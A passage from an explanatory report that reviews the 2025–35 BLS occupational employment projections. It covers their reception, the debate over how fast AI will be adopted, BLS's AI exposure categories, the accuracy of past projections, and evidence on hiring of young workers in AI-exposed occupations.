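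The years in between matter to people choosing a trade. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so someone who starts in late 2026 will finish in 2030 or 2031, and BLS has no projection for either year.

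## How the projections were received and how they compare with employment since

Reporters compared the August 2026 projections with warnings that AI would soon put many people out of work. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* contrasted the projections' "more nuanced picture" with talk of an "AI job apocalypse". In Fortune, Ma wrote that the growth rates for data scientists and research scientists "add hope for office workers" after AI company leaders had predicted that such an apocalypse was imminent. Ma added that two of those leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had since backed away from some of their predictions.

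The projections can't resolve that argument because BLS assumes full employment in 2035. BLS projects that data scientists and research scientists will together gain about 104,000 jobs, far fewer than the 752,100 that office and administrative support will lose. Neither article mentions that BLS had just cut its projection for software developers.

Josh Bersin, a human resources industry analyst, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *US Workforce In 2035* (2026), inferring from the slow projected growth in total employment that many companies will be short of workers. But BLS says in its technical note that it projects neither an overall shortage nor a surplus of workers. The slow job growth in the projections mostly reflects slow growth in the number of workers, and can't show that employers will want more people than they can find.

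Career advice often repeats growth rates without saying how many jobs they represent. In its summary of the 2024–34 projections, ACTE, an association for career and technical education, listed wind turbine technicians as the fastest-growing occupation, at 50 percent, but did not say that this meant 6,800 jobs nationwide. College Transitions' *Careers AI Will Reshape, Not Replace* gives the 28.5 percent growth rate for security analysts alongside an AI exposure score, also without a job count. In *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, the hosts rounded the same rate to 29 percent and told a listener who works in security that his job was safe. BLS had projected 52,100 new jobs for security analysts, about a fifth of the number it projected for software developers, whose growth rate was much lower. Less than four months after the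 episode, BLS cut the rate for security analysts to 21.0 percent. Some advice does include job numbers, such as BioSpace's *Data Scientist Fourth Fastest-Growing U.S. Job, Says BLS*, which gives them along with the growth rate.

### The dispute over past technologies

The more serious disagreement is over whether earlier technologies are a guide to AI. BLS writes in its August 2026 factsheet that its assumption of progress at the historical pace has "generally proven strong", partly because employers and workers need time to fit a new technology into their business. This argument is about adoption, so the ample evidence that AI itself is improving quickly doesn't directly refute it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), for example, cites a software engineering benchmark on which AI's score rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024.

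Satyadhar Joshi, a doctoral candidate, challenges the adoption argument in *Enhancing BLS Methodologies for Projecting AI's Impact on Employment* (2026). Joshi accepts that adoption was slow at first and cites an estimate that fewer than 10 percent of US firms used AI regularly in mid-2025. But firms have to modernize their data and reorganize before AI is of much use to them, and adoption could speed up after that. A projection based on the slow early years would miss any such acceleration. Joshi wants BLS to rescore occupations' tasks every quarter, draw on job postings and records of AI use, and count jobs lost and jobs created separately.

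BLS responds to this kind of criticism by saying that it revises the projections every year and has no data showing which industries AI will make more productive. Annual revision is a good answer for BLS, but it doesn't help a student who has already chosen a degree. However, Joshi's proposals would mostly help BLS detect change sooner. They wouldn't help it estimate how much more software or legal advice customers will buy once AI makes it cheaper, and the projections depend heavily on that estimate.

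BLS could also publish a second scenario in which AI spreads quickly, much as it did for the pandemic in the 2019–29 round. This would leave the main projection unchanged. An AI-generated abstract of Ethan Heppner's *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (2024) includes a related proposal that BLS give ranges of uncertainty.

Cunningham (2026) explains in *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* that the state's 2024–34 projections adopt BLS's assumption of gradual change, including the view that technology takes longer to displace workers than technologists expect. Oregon also applies BLS's adjustments to occupations' shares of each industry. It projects growth of 32.5 percent for data scientists, or 895 jobs. This is close to the national 33.5 percent, but it isn't independent support for the BLS projection because Oregon uses the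 same assumptions and adjustments. Oregon's projection for the computer systems design industry differs more, at 10 percent compared with 15.8 percent nationally.

### Exposure to AI and projected growth

With the 2025–35 projections, BLS sorted 831 occupations into four groups by AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how it combined five outside sources. Three are theoretical. One of these uses survey respondents' judgments of whether ten applications of AI relate to the abilities a job requires, and two use ratings of whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two sources match actual use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to occupations' tasks or activities.

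Because the sources use different scales, BLS converts each score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then takes the median of each occupation's theoretical ranks and the median of its two usage ranks, and an algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and usage ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 would have medians of 0.8 and 0.6. Some sources don't cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the other data.

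Ranks only compare occupations with one another, so if every occupation's score doubled, none would change groups. The theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, although the usage data run into 2025. The groups also don't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that does the work instead. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the very high group has 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total. It includes customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to fall by 5 percent, and web developers, for whom it expects growth of nearly 4 percent.

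Data scientists and security analysts probably belong in the upper groups and electricians in a lower one, judging by a separate measure from the Upjohn Institute, a labor research organization. The institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) reports that Michael Horrigan and Erik Vasilauskas scored 2,087 work activities. About three-quarters of employment in computer and mathematical occupations fell in their most exposed quarter, while physical work generally ranked much lower.

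An occupation's exposure to AI is only weakly related to the growth BLS projects for it. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) compares the 2024–34 projections with "observed exposure", a measure of how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude. The measure gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a worker. For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. On this estimate, computer programmers, the most exposed occupation at 75 percent, would grow 4.5 points less over the decade than an occupation with no exposure. A purely theoretical measure of exposure showed no relation to projected growth.

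They treat the result as some validation of their measure because BLS made its projections independently. The projections are not quite independent, however, since BLS staff had used older published exposure scores to choose which occupations to study. The relation may be weak partly because highly exposed jobs vary so much. Among occupations in their most exposed quarter, Horrigan and Vasilauskas found that BLS projected 7.2 percent growth for those that typically require a bachelor's degree or more, and a 4.2 percent decline for those that require some college or an associate's degree.

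### How accurate earlier rounds were

BLS is better at projecting which occupations will grow than how much they will grow. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 found that the projections were right about growth or decline for 86 percent of occupational groups. This is an easier test than it sounds, because most groups grow when total employment does. For some older rounds, BLS also checked whether it had correctly identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy. It had done so 52 percent of the time for 2008–18 and 57 percent of the time for a round that ended before employment had recovered from the 2007–09 recession.

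In *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020), Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, took the size of changes into account when comparing the 2010–20 projections with changes in occupations' shares of the workforce up to 2019. The projections accounted for 25.6 percent of the variation in those changes. A well-known index of automation risk accounted for 18.5 percent by itself and added 8.3 percentage points when combined with the projections. Exposure scores might therefore improve the BLS projections, although that index predates generative AI. Kristen Broady of the Chicago Fed also found in 2026 that employment had fallen on average in occupations once rated at high or moderate risk of automation, but there were large gains and losses at every level of risk.

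Massenkoff checked editions of the BLS career guide from the 1940s to the 1990s and told The Indicator from Planet Money that the third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57 percent over two decades, compared with 12 percent for the bottom third. Past growth explained much of this difference, and BLS predicted growth only slightly better than extending past trends would have. That is encouraging for an occupation like data science, which was already growing fast, but it is little evidence of whether BLS can foresee a break in the trend.

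The record for industries is worse. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* found that the agency correctly projected the direction of employment change for 69 percent of major sectors in 2014–24. BLS underestimated employment in all the sectors it now connects most closely with AI.

| Sector | BLS projection for 2024 | Actual employment, 2024 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 6,929,000 | 8,212,000 | 15.6% |
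| Utilities | 505,000 | 591,000 | 14.6% |
| Information | 2,713,000 | 2,943,000 | 7.8% |
| Professional and business services | 20,986,000 | 22,621,000 | 7.2% |
| All nonfarm wage and salary jobs | 149,132,000 | 158,569,000 | 6.0% |

BLS had expected utilities and information, the sector that includes data centers, to lose jobs. Part of each error comes from total employment, which grew by 1.3 percent a year instead of the projected 0.6 percent. BLS takes that total from its macroeconomic model, and the *Projections Evaluations Homepage* notes that BLS did not evaluate the macroeconomic projections for this round. BLS did compare its industry projections with those of a simple statistical model and came closer in 12 of 16 sectors. But the simple model put construction at only 3.5 million jobs in 2024, so it was easy to come closer in that sector.

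### The 2023–33 round after two years

Two years of the decade covered by the 2023–33 projections have passed. If an occupation were to meet its projection by adding the same number of jobs every year, it would have reached 20 percent of its projected growth by 2025.

| Occupation | 2023 | 2025 | Projected for 2033 | Share of projected growth reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 202,900 | 275,600 | 276,000 | 99% |
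| Solar photovoltaic installers | 25,000 | 31,100 | 37,000 | 51% |
| Electricians | 779,800 | 821,000 | 864,100 | 49% |
| Information security analysts | 180,700 | 192,900 | 239,800 | 21% |
| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 1,717,800 | 1,995,700 | 8% |
| Wind turbine service technicians | 11,400 | 11,800 | 18,200 | 6% |
| All occupations | 167.8 million | 170.3 million | 174.6 million | 36% |

Employment of data scientists grew almost as much in two years as BLS had projected for ten. The earlier 2021–31 projection was also too low. It implied about 153,500 data scientists in 2031, but there were already more than 200,000 by 2023. Atalay found that BLS also underestimated the growth in mathematical science workers in the 2010s. Heppner's abstract gives growth of 553 percent for data scientists, compared with a projected 23 percent, but they had no official category before 2018, so the comparison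 must use another category for the earlier years.

Growth in data scientist employment may be slowing. BLS's figures rose by 43,000 from 2023 to 2024 and by 29,700 the following year. But BLS now projects a gain of only about 9,500 jobs a year up to 2035. Unless growth slows much further, this projection will again be too low.

Employment of software developers has fallen most clearly short of its projection. BLS projected that it would grow more than four times as fast as total employment, but both have grown by about 1.5 percent. To reach the 2033 projection, the occupation would have to add almost 35,000 jobs a year, compared with about 13,000 a year so far. AI coding tools may be one cause, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could also have slowed growth. Employment of security analysts is on pace to meet its projection.

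Employment in the computer systems design industry, which employs many developers, was also somewhat behind an older projection. The BLS projections for 2019–29 implied that the industry would grow from about 2.2 million jobs to 2.78 million. By 2024, halfway through the period, it had about 2.44 million jobs and had achieved 42 percent of the projected increase.

All of these comparisons are rough. The employer survey behind the occupational figures combines answers collected over three years, so a sudden change shows up late. Job titles are a particular problem in counting data scientists, because the count can rise without anyone being hired when a company gives that title to a statistician or business analyst. BLS also warns that changes to the official list of occupations, most recently in 2010 and 2018, complicate comparisons over longer periods.

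### Young workers

BLS doesn't divide its occupational projections by age, so an occupation can grow as projected and still become harder to enter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

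Older workers show no comparable gap, and the economists find no widespread loss of jobs. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Their findings on total employment so far fit the gradual change that BLS assumes. Among young workers, the gap comes mainly from less hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing jobs. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when the economists leave out computer occupations and technology firms.

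The paper doesn't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the estimates account for the education that occupations require, and employment trends in more and less exposed jobs already differed somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that estimates controlling for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

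Massenkoff and McCrory found a weaker sign of the same thing in a government household survey. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14 percent lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. They found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers. In a review, Brookings, a Washington research institute, called the evidence on AI and employment inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

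If the gap is real, it matters a lot to students who consult BLS's career guide. BLS's figure of about 23,400 openings a year for data scientists doesn't show how many will go to new graduates.
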